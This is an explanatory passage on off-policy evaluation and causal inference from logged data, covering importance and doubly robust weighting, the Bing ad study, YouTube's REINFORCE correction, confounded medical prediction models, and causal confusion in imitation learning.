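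Self-normalising divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. For a policy that always shows the quiz, each quiz visit has a weight of 2,500. If the quiz had happened to appear on seven visits instead of four, with five clicks, the plain estimate would have been 1.25 clicks per visit, which is impossible. The self-normalised estimate would have been 5/7, or 0.71. Self-normalising introduces a small bias and can conceal poor coverage. For example, if the log had contained no quizzes, the self-normalised estimate for the policy with 10% quizzes would be the click rate of calm stories.

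In that case, the average weight would be 0.9, which is a warning sign because it should be close to 1. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) ran this check on more than 100 million banner advertisements from the company Criteo in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. For a policy that filled two-product banners uniformly at random, the average weight was 0.93, and its 99% interval excluded 1. They caution that self-normalised estimates can fail badly when the weights vary this much.

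A different approach is to train a reward model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward, and to average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This is the direct method. It needs no weights, but the model is least reliable where the log has few examples. A doubly robust estimator combines the two, using weights to correct the model's errors on the logged actions:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

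Suppose the news page's model correctly predicts a click rate of 0.20 for calm stories but predicts 0.25 for alarming ones, whose logged rate is 0.30. For the policy with 90% alarming stories, the direct method gives 0.245. Weighting the 0.05 gap on alarming stories by 9 and averaging over all logged visits adds 0.045, which corrects the estimate to 0.29. If the model is right, its errors in the last term average out to zero even when the weights are wrong. *GrowthHacker* (2025) states that, in general, the estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging policy's probabilities are correct.

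Doubly robust estimation also helps when both the assumed probabilities and the reward model are wrong. If the owner believes the page drew alarming stories with probability 0.2, the weight on those stories drops to 4.5. Plain weighting then gives about 0.16, while the doubly robust estimate is about 0.27. But someone has to train and check a reward model, and a very large weight on a record still multiplies the model's error on that record.

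### Long sequences

When a policy acts many times in a row, the weight has to cover the whole trajectory. The starting distribution and the environment's transitions are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight is a product over the steps. *PERRY* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

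Computing this product doesn't require knowing how the environment works, but the product quickly becomes useless as the number of steps grows. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy takes a fixed action at each of 20 steps. Each matching step doubles a log's weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. Only one log in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ matches at every step, and its weight is 1,048,576. A million logs would contain about one match on average, so the estimate would depend on the outcome of a single run.

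A modest change of policy also makes the estimate unreliable, but only after more steps. If the new policy takes one of the two actions with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per step. The effective sample size of 10,000 trajectories is about 115 after 20 steps and practically zero after 100.

The same multiplication happens within a single web page with several items. In the Criteo data, the inverse of the logged probability averaged 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. Lefortier and colleagues compared learning methods only on the one-product banners.

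Leaving out some of the factors reduces the variance. A reward at the fifth step can't depend on the action at the sixth, so its weight needs only the factors up to the fifth. This does little for rewards that arrive late. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on logged sessions and experiments with keeping at most $K$ factors, which limits the variance but corrects for only part of the difference between the policies.

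### Weighting state visits

The product treats every history as unique, even when two histories lead to the same state. If the state contains everything that matters for the future, the weights can use the state-visit distribution instead. The average reward per step is then

$$\sum_s d^{\pi_0}(s) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\pi_0}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\; r(s,a).$$

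Each record now has one ratio for its state and one for its action, however long the run. In the earlier shop example, a full shelf sells out by the next morning with probability 0.2. This time the logs come from a manager who reorders on half of the empty mornings, so the shelf is empty on 28.6% of mornings in the long run. Under a policy that reorders on only a quarter of empty mornings, that share rises to 44.4%. The state ratio is 1.56 for an empty shelf and 0.78 for a full one. Multiplying by the action ratio gives a weight of 2.33 for an empty morning without a reorder and 0.78 for every other morning. The product for a year's log would have about a hundred factors, each equal to 0.5 or 1.5.

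Nobody has observed $d^\pi$, because the new policy has never run. An estimator can still find the state ratio from the logged transitions. In the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the estimator chooses ratios that make the reweighted log balance in the same way. In the shop, after reweighting, 11.1% of all mornings have a full shelf and are followed by a morning with an empty one, and 33.3% have an empty shelf and are followed by another empty morning. These add up to 44.4%, which is also the reweighted share of empty mornings.

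Simple algebra gives the ratio when there are two states, but with millions an engineer must fit a model of it, and errors in that model bias the estimate. The method depends heavily on how the state is described. If the shop's customers give up after two days without stock and the state records only "empty", all empty mornings get the same weight even though their expected sales differ. A state that never appears in the manager's logs still gets no weight.

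### The Bing study

Bottou and colleagues worked on the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They kept sequences short by treating each results page as a separate trial. Advertisers bid for clicks, and a statistical model estimates the probability that a user will click each ad. An ad's score is its bid multiplied by that probability. Ads whose score exceeds a minimum, called the reserve, can appear in the "mainline" above the search results, where users notice them more than in the sidebar.

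The study describes this system with equations, each giving one quantity as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. A user's intent leads to a query. The query and the advertisers' stock of ads determine the eligible ads and their bids. The model scores the eligible ads, and the scores and bids determine the page layout and the price of a click. The layout and the user's intent determine the clicks, and clicks and prices determine the revenue. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal graph. The engineers designed most of these steps, but they had no formula for how intent becomes a query or how a user decides to click.

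Bottou and colleagues treat pages as repeated trials by assuming that users' intent and the stock of ads come from a fixed distribution that earlier pages don't affect. They call this the isolation assumption and acknowledge that it holds only approximately, since poor ads drive users away and high prices change later bids. They therefore recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

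#### A conclusion that reverses

Bottou and colleagues examined whether the click model should take into account how attractive the ad above it is. They drew two groups of 2,000 pages, split by whether the model gave the top mainline ad a click probability below 15%, and counted clicks on the second ad.

| Top ad's estimated click probability | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
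|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, the second ad gets more clicks below an attractive top ad, but within each of the two right-hand columns it gets fewer. Bottou and colleagues think this is most likely because people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also produce high estimates for every ad. Splitting the pages by the second ad's estimate removes much of the effect of this intent to buy. The differences are small for these counts, and sampling error could account for any of them, so the table illustrates the danger better than it supports a conclusion about ads.

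Even from a correct reading, the engineers could not tell what to do. A click model that accounted for the negative effect would give lower estimates for second ads on commercial searches, and more of those ads would drop to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expect that Bing would then lose clicks and money even though the model became more accurate.

#### Asking "what if" of 22 million pages

To get data free of confounding, they multiplied the mainline reserves on each page by a random number. The multiplier averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. Over five weeks they collected 22 million pages. To estimate what would have happened under a different setting of the reserves, they weighted each page by the probability density of its recorded multiplier under that setting, divided by its density in the experiment. They could therefore use one log to evaluate many settings,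 including reserves that varied by query.

For each change in the reserves, the study estimated the number of mainline ads, the clicks and the revenue per page, with 95% intervals. The inner interval widened sharply for changes outside the range that the random multipliers had covered. The revenue estimate was the least certain of the three, because advertisers pay high prices on a few competitive queries.

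As a check, a second set of pages ran over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation itself slightly raised the number of mainline ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The close match is good evidence that the weights were right, but it can't test the isolation assumption, because Bing assigned pages to the two sets at random and users and advertisers saw a mixture of both.

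Bottou and colleagues then used the causal graph to make the estimates more precise. Users never see the scores, so a page would have received the same clicks under any multiplier that produced the same layout. In the weights, they therefore replaced the density of the exact multiplier with the probability of drawing any multiplier that gives the observed layout. This made the weights less extreme and considerably narrowed the inner intervals on the same data. The method works only if every causal path from the change to the outcome runs through the layout. Revenue also depends on the scores through prices, so the weights for revenue had to include the prices of the clicked ads.

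#### Small changes around an equilibrium

The last part of the study relaxes the isolation assumption for advertisers. Suppose advertiser $j$ values a click at $v_j$, expects $C_j$ clicks for a total payment of $P_j$, and sets its bid $b_j$ to maximise $v_j C_j - P_j$. At the best bid, a slight increase brings in as much value as it costs, so the value of a click equals the extra payment divided by the extra clicks:

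$$v_j = \frac{\partial P_j / \partial b_j}{\partial C_j / \partial b_j}.$$

Bing can estimate both derivatives from randomised logs, which gives it $v_j$. It cannot randomise the bids, because advertisers expect prices based on what they bid. But an ad's score is its bid times its estimated click probability, so multiplying the probability by a random factor produces the same layout as multiplying the bid by that factor.

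Now let Bing make a tiny change to a setting $\theta$ of its own. If the advertisers return to their best bids, differentiating the condition above shows how fast each bid moves with the setting, $db_j/d\theta$. Any measure $M$, such as clicks per page, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial b_j}\,\frac{db_j}{d\theta}.$$

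The first term is the effect with bids frozen, which the weighting method already estimates. The sum adds the advertisers' reactions. This was an early way to account for the environment's response without waiting months for a live test, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the change is small, that advertisers know what their bids bring, and that their ads appear often enough to measure. It omits advertisers who would enter the market after the change, and it fails when an advertiser can't find a satisfactory bid. Bottou and colleagues leave users' reactions for later work.

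### Off-policy correction at YouTube

The same weights can be used to train a policy as well as evaluate one. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model that picks candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. It uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE assumes the data come from the policy being trained, but YouTube's logs came from several older recommenders.

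Without correction, the algorithm favors actions that were already common in the log. In a simple simulation with no states, Chen and colleagues show that it ends up choosing each action with probability proportional to the action's reward times its frequency in the log. On the news page, it would still show calm stories on about 86% of visits, even though alarming ones had the higher click rate.

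The full correction has a state-visit ratio, the ratio for the current action and a product of ratios for later actions. YouTube keeps only the ratio for the current action, which adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. It had no logged probabilities, because the team didn't control many of the older recommenders and some were deterministic. A second output of the neural network therefore learns to predict which video the older systems would have recommended. The weights are capped at $e^3$, about 20.

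YouTube also shows many videos at once, so making a video more probable helps little once it is almost certain to be on the page. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each update by $K(1-\pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of videos drawn. For $K = 16$, this factor is about 14 for a video with probability 0.01 and about 0.6 for one with probability 0.2. Shrinking the updates for videos that are already probable leaves room for other good videos.

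They tested each part on live traffic.

| Change | Effect in the live test |
|---|---|
| Add training data from a randomised policy shown to 5% of users | Watch time +0.07% |
| Add the basic correction | Videos viewed +0.53%; no significant change in watch time |
| Add the multi-video correction with $K = 16$ | Watch time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
| Return to $K = 1$ | Watch time −0.66% |
| Raise the cap on weights from $e^3$ to $e^5$ | Watch time −0.52% |

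Each test started from a different version of the production system, so the effects can't be added together. The result for the cap is the most instructive because it shows the harm variance can do. Weights closer to the theoretically correct ones made the recommender worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a few logged recommendations that happened to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) judges the overall gain to be small, real and well measured.

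### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Malmir and colleagues at Meta ran the best recent test of evaluation itself. They had one production policy and five candidates for ranking ads, and each of the six served a share of live traffic, so the team knew its true click rate. Meta's logs contain no usable action probabilities, because auctions, filters and caching alter what the ranking model chose. So the team trained a classifier to predict which policy had produced a given impression (one display of an ad to one user) and computed the weights from its predictions.

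Doubly robust estimates missed the true click rates by about 2% on average, plain weighting by 4%, and reward models alone by 12 to 14%. Plain weighting picked the best of the five candidates in 24% of 50 random subsamples, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the best doubly robust version did so in 44%. The candidates were nearly tied, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that a live test should decide between them. In their simulations, where the candidates differed more, the same doubly robust method picked the best candidate in 90% of trials with poor overlap between the policies, compared with 60% for plain weighting.

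Live A/B tests can also pick the wrong policy, because each policy serves different users and one may look better by chance. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that an A/B test can make this mistake more often than offline evaluation, even though it measures each policy more accurately. Offline estimates for two policies use the same log, so many of their errors are in the same direction and cancel when the policies are compared. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) adds importance weights to A/B tests, so that users who saw one policy also count towards the estimate for a similar one. It leaves long sequences of actions to future work.

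*Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that real logs are scarce for which the new policy's true value is known, and most other comparisons rely on simulation. Li (2026) built artificial logs from five public datasets to evaluate rules such as "treat the top 20% of customers" in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* Where the true value was known exactly, the typical error was 3% for doubly robust estimates and 6% for plain weighting.

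Li also found that choosing a rule and scoring it on the same data inflates the score, because the choice favours rules that happened to do well in that log by chance. Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another reduced this bias by 58 to 92%, but the resulting score estimates the performance of the procedure for finding rules rather than of the specific rule the firm will deploy.

The largest errors came from estimating the action probabilities. With the exact probabilities, plain weighting was biased by more than 10% in 6% of the test settings. With estimated probabilities, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Estimation also made the effective sample size unreliable. When the estimate gave every customer the same probability, the effective sample size looked best where the true overlap was worst. Li cautions that this logging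 policy was unusually hard to model and that a simpler one would cause smaller errors. But the policy used only information in the records, so all of these errors arose without a hidden confounder.

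## Logs that hide why actions were taken

Importance weights can't correct for a confounder that isn't recorded in the log. A model trained on such a log can predict new records accurately and still be dangerous to act on. Medical researchers ran into this problem in the mid-1990s, when they tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

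### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in that project. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5.

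Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, they couldn't inspect the networks for similar patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

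Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It matched or beat less readable models, with an AUC of 0.857, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains those results as well. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but has to notice the problem first. The data also provide little evidence about the correct curve, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care.

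In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, while doctors need to predict what would happen if that care changed.

### Adjusting for a recorded cause

The difference between the insurer's question and the doctor's is the difference between $P(Y \mid A)$ and $P(Y \mid do(A))$. Let $x$ be a recorded cause of both the action and the outcome. Then

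$$P(y \mid A = a) = \sum_x P(y \mid a, x)\, P(x \mid a),$$

$$P(y \mid do(A = a)) = \sum_x P(y \mid a, x)\, P(x).$$

Both formulas average the same outcome rates and differ only in the last factor. The first uses the mix of cases that received action $a$, while the second uses the mix in the whole population, because forcing an action doesn't change who is in the population.

Suppose, as before, that an editor ran most of the news page's alarming stories when there was big news. Splitting the log by whether there was big news might give these click rates:

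| Item in the slot | Big-news visits | Quiet visits | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming story | 35% (280 of 800) | 10% (20 of 200) | 30% (300 of 1,000) |
| Calm story | 40% (400 of 1,000) | 17.5% (1,400 of 8,000) | 20% (1,800 of 9,000) |

Big news accounts for 18% of all visits but 80% of the visits with an alarming story. Adjustment weights big news by its 18% share of all visits, which gives alarming stories a click rate of $0.18 \times 0.35 + 0.82 \times 0.10 = 14.5\%$ and calm stories about 21.6%. As in Bing's click table, the comparison reverses once the data are split. A policy trained on the right-hand column would run alarming stories on every visit, and the page's click rate would fall from 21% to 14.5%, even if readers never tired of those stories.

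Importance weights computed separately for big-news and quiet visits give the same 14.5%. Both methods still require the earlier conditions on confounders and coverage, and the recorded cause must also come before the action. If the owner adjusted for how long readers stayed on the page, which the story itself affects, the adjustment would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The pneumonia data don't meet the more basic requirement that the action be recorded, because none of the 46 features describes the care a patient received.

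### Predicting the outcome without treatment

In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) argue that a model meant to guide decisions should predict the potential outcome $Y[a]$, which is the outcome a person would have if action $a$ were taken. A doctor deciding whether a patient can safely go home needs a prediction of $Y[\varnothing]$, the outcome if nothing is done. Ordinary supervised learning instead predicts the outcome under the treatments doctors usually give such patients.

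Two assumptions connect $Y[a]$ to the records:

$$P(Y[a] \mid X) = P(Y[a] \mid A = a, X) = P(Y \mid A = a, X).$$

The first equality relies on the assumption of no unmeasured confounders, which means that among people with the same recorded features $X$, the choice of action is independent of how they would respond. The second relies on consistency, which means that the recorded outcome for someone who received $a$ is their $Y[a]$.

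Schulam and Saria extend this to patients whom doctors measure and treat at irregular times. They model a patient's health as a curve, with separate terms for the effect of each treatment, and they also model when doctors measure and treat. The model can then predict the curve without future treatments. This needs stronger versions of the assumptions. For example, the timing of a treatment can't depend on anything unrecorded that predicts the patient's future health.

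Schulam and Saria tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew what would have happened without treatment. They trained both models on data from three treatment policies and tested them all on the same patients. Policies A and B satisfied the assumptions, but policy C did not. At hour 12 in hospital, each model predicted how ill a patient would be at hour 24 if nobody intervened.

| Policy in the training data | Model | Average change in risk score from A | Rank correlation with A | AUC |
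|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | – | – | 0.853 |
| A | Counterfactual | – | – | 0.872 |
| B | Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| B | Counterfactual | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| C | Ordinary | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| C | Counterfactual | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

On a risk scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by 0.083 on average when the only difference was which doctors had treated the patients in the training data. The counterfactual model's scores barely changed, except under policy C, where they were nearly as unstable as the ordinary model's. Under that policy, its ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's did.

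No statistical test on the records can show which of these situations a hospital is in. Training only on untreated patients doesn't help either, because doctors had reasons to leave those patients untreated. Schulam and Saria also applied the method to 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure. They could measure how well it predicted the course of the illness under the treatments patients received, but they could not check its predictions for other treatments without a new trial.

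### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most medical prediction models come from records that include some patients who already received the treatment in question. Hospitals usually check such a model's accuracy, sometimes again after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass one common version of this check while harming patients.

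In their example, a clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive six months, then treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours don't survive as long, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

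As a made-up example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it. Deployment lowers overall survival from 55% to 45% but raises the model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.65. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the clinic has stopped treating the patients the model predicted would do badly.

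A rise in AUC doesn't always mean harm. If the clinic had previously treated nobody, using the same model would have led it to treat patients with slow-growing tumours, who would have benefited only if the therapy worked for them. The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The high-risk group then has fewer heart attacks, which makes it harder to distinguish from the low-risk group, so the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

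Calibration is a stricter check. A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed rates, so that half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model loses calibration because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% survive after deployment. A model that improves outcomes also loses calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it made no difference to outcomes. Either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment changed only where it has no effect.

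The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. To test whether a particular model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without its predictions and compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence because other things may have changed at the same time.

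### More input, worse driving

A policy that copies an expert can similarly mistake why the expert acted. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking in the demonstrations accurately from the light alone. But when that network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. A second network with the dashboard hidden has to use another cue, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

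Relying on the brake light causes no errors in the demonstrations because the expert always controls it. When the cloned policy drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer correlates with what an expert would do. More recordings of the same kind don't help, since the light is on during braking in all of them.

Driving policies show the same symptom when they receive a record of the car's recent movement. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in a realistic video game, where the policy with this history predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269 on the study's measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

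#### One policy for every candidate graph

De Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs the expert actually used. With $n$ inputs, each of which either causes the expert's action or doesn't, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They write a graph as a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones and train one network on all of them:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_G\left[\ell\left(f_\phi(X \odot G,\, G),\, A\right)\right].$$

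For each training example, the procedure draws a random $G$ and computes $X \odot G$, which sets an input to zero wherever $G$ has a zero. The network receives this product and $G$, which identifies the missing inputs, and learns to predict the expert's action $A$ from the remaining ones. After training, an engineer can fix any $G$ and get a policy that uses only the inputs $G$ keeps.

Choosing the right graph $G$ requires more evidence than the demonstrations provide. In one version, the method picks a graph, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then uses linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and samples the next graph, favouring those with high predicted reward. The regression estimates only about one number per input, so the method doesn't have to test every graph, of which there are more than a billion with just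 30 inputs. In the other version, an expert labels the states on which the candidate policies disagree most, and the method favours graphs whose policies match the expert's answers.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. Ordinary cloning then needed far more demonstrations to do well, or failed completely, even though its error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero. On the control tasks, running policies for a few tens of episodes identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward. A well-known adversarial method took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one of those tasks. Expert labels also helped on both control tasks. DAgger, which has an expert label the states the learner visits, needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards.

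Running policies in the games matched the reward available without the added input in two of the three, but using expert labels did not work. De Haan and colleagues think the labels failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. The method also assumes that each input represents one separate thing, and rewards fell when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs of one control task. For images, another network first has to break the picture into separate parts.

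Running candidate policies and asking an expert about states the expert would not have reached are both interventions, and both require more than the original log. In a game, it is safe to try a policy that brakes only when the brake light is on, but on a road that policy could kill someone.

### Repeating the last action

The previous action is the most common false cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call reliance on it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and illustrate it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green and accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only in the frame where the light changes, but when it controls the car, it never drives off. Its error rate per step is 1% over 100 frames, and lower still if the wait is longer,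 even though it is certain to depart from the expert at some point in the run.

Wen and colleagues expect a clone to copy the expert's last action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the inputs reveal the last one, as two consecutive camera frames usually do. They trained clones on six simulated robots with two frames of input and tested how well another model could predict each action from the nine before it. On all six, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the expert. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started to move.

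Wen and colleagues train the policy against an adversary that predicts the last action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action. Training penalizes the policy when the adversary succeeds. This encourages the policy to discard information that only identifies the last action, while letting it keep whatever the two actions have in common. Removing all information about the last action would not work, because the next action usually resembles it.

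In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that uses the expert's gaze during training. They recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. An additional training loss encourages the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image that the person looked at in that moment or shortly before or after it. The trained policy runs without an eye tracker. Its gain over ordinary cloning was 179% larger than that of the next best method on Atari and 76% larger in the driving simulator. If the next best method had added 10 points to cloning's score, *GABRIL* would have added about 28 on Atari and 18 in driving. These figures compare improvements, so they don't show how often the car drove safely.

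The method's theory assumes that people look only at things that matter for the decision. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted, which is one reason they combine the gaze loss with the ordinary loss. Gaze also can't help when the misleading cue is in the same place as the useful one.

Hiding the cue may only lead a policy to rely on a similar one. *Aero-VPA* (2026) found that a learned control policy for agile flight was copying its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, which carries nearly the same information.

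A policy can also make the opposite mistake to copying, and depend too little on its past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) compared older policies, which output a single best action, with diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise. On three simulated tasks, the diffusion policies' actions depended on their past actions much less than the demonstrator's did. For those policies, the paper proposes extra training in predicting past actions, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues do. An engineer therefore has to measure whether a policy depends too much or too little on its past actions before choosing a remedy.

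### When the confounder is missing from the log

Suppose the news page's log doesn't record whether there was big news. The owner then has only the right-hand column of the earlier table, where alarming stories look better. They can calculate how wrong this comparison might be, look for another variable to stand in for big news, or run an experiment.

#### Bounds

Even without assuming anything about the editor's reasons, the owner can use the log to work out a range for each kind of story's click rate. Readers clicked an alarming story on 3% of all visits. Nobody knows whether an alarming story would have drawn a click on the 90% of visits that showed a calm one, so if every visit had shown an alarming story, the click rate would have been between 3% and 93%. For calm stories, the range is 18% to 28%. These ranges overlap, so the owner can't tell from them which kind would get more clicks.

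Narrower bounds require a limit on the strength of the hidden cause. A common form of sensitivity analysis assumes that it can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most some factor $\Lambda$. The overall odds of an alarming story are 1 to 9, which gives each alarming visit an importance weight of 10. If $\Lambda = 2$, the odds on any particular visit could be anywhere from 1 to 18 up to 2 to 9, and the weight could be anywhere from 19 down to 5.5. The weights must still average 10. Giving the lowest possible weight to every alarming visit with a click produces the lowest click rate consistent with the log, 16.5%, and giving those visits the highest weight produces 57%. In general, the lower bound for alarming stories and the upper bound for calm ones are

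$$0.03 + \frac{0.27}{\Lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.18 + 0.02\,\Lambda.$$

The two bounds meet at 21% when $\Lambda = 1.5$. If we ignore sampling error, a hidden cause weaker than $\Lambda = 1.5$ could not account for the apparent lead of alarming stories, but a stronger one might.

The owner can't tell from the log how large $\Lambda$ should be. In the earlier table, big news raised the odds of an alarming story from 1:9 to 8:10, a factor of 7.2. An owner who assumed a factor of at most 2 would have concluded that the click rate was at least 16.5%, when it was 14.5%. The bounds also widen quickly when a policy acts many times, because the factors multiply over the steps, as importance weights do.

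#### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden cause. Suppose the news page's software tagged each visit as big news or quiet, and a random tenth of the tags are wrong. Adjusting for the tag gives 21.8% for alarming stories and 20.6% for calm ones, so alarming stories still rank higher, the reverse of the true order. Treating a noisy measurement as if it were the confounder removes only part of the error.

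If the owner knows how often the tag is wrong, algebra can remove the remaining bias. The tag marks 740 of the 1,000 alarming visits as big news. If the tag is wrong 10% of the time and the true number is $B$, then $0.9B + 0.1(1000 - B) = 740$, so $B = 800$. The same calculation for the clicks and for the calm stories recovers the whole table, and therefore the correct rates. When the error rate is unknown, these methods need more proxies with unrelated errors. All of them assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the action or the outcome. If someone had added the tags afterwards and tended to write "big news" on stories that drew many clicks, the calculation would give a wrong answer without any warning.

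*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the same difficulty for a policy that copies an expert. The expert acts partly on a hidden variable, and the learner sees only proxies for it, which may arrive late, as laboratory results do. Ordinary cloning predicts the expert's action from the recorded state, with or without the proxies. The paper instead examines how the expert's action would change if someone intervened to set the state, because only that relationship can be expected to hold when the mix of states changes.

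#### Fresh experiments

The owner can also rule out confounding by having the software pick the story at random on some visits. About 460 random visits for each kind of story would be enough to detect the difference between 14.5% and 21.6% four times out of five. A news page loses little by doing this. In medicine, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to randomise care just to get cleaner data, although randomising which doctors see a prediction may be acceptable.

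An experiment avoids assumptions about the editor but requires assumptions about the future. Its readers must resemble those the new policy will serve, and the story shown to one reader must not affect another reader's clicks. Neither the log nor a random trial on 920 of 10,000 visits can show how readers would react to a page full of alarming stories.

### Causal estimates under continued training

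An estimate of $P(Y \mid do(A))$ assumes a fixed causal structure, in which the same things cause clicks or deaths after deployment as before, with the same strength. Continued training on people can change both the causes and their strength. If the news page retrains its policy every night, earlier versions partly shape its readers' tastes, so the 14.5% that was correct for last year's readers may no longer be correct.

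*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The model predicts a survival chance below 10% for people who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO. Their survival then gets worse. If ECMO later improves, the hospital's records won't show that it could save these patients, because none of them receive it.

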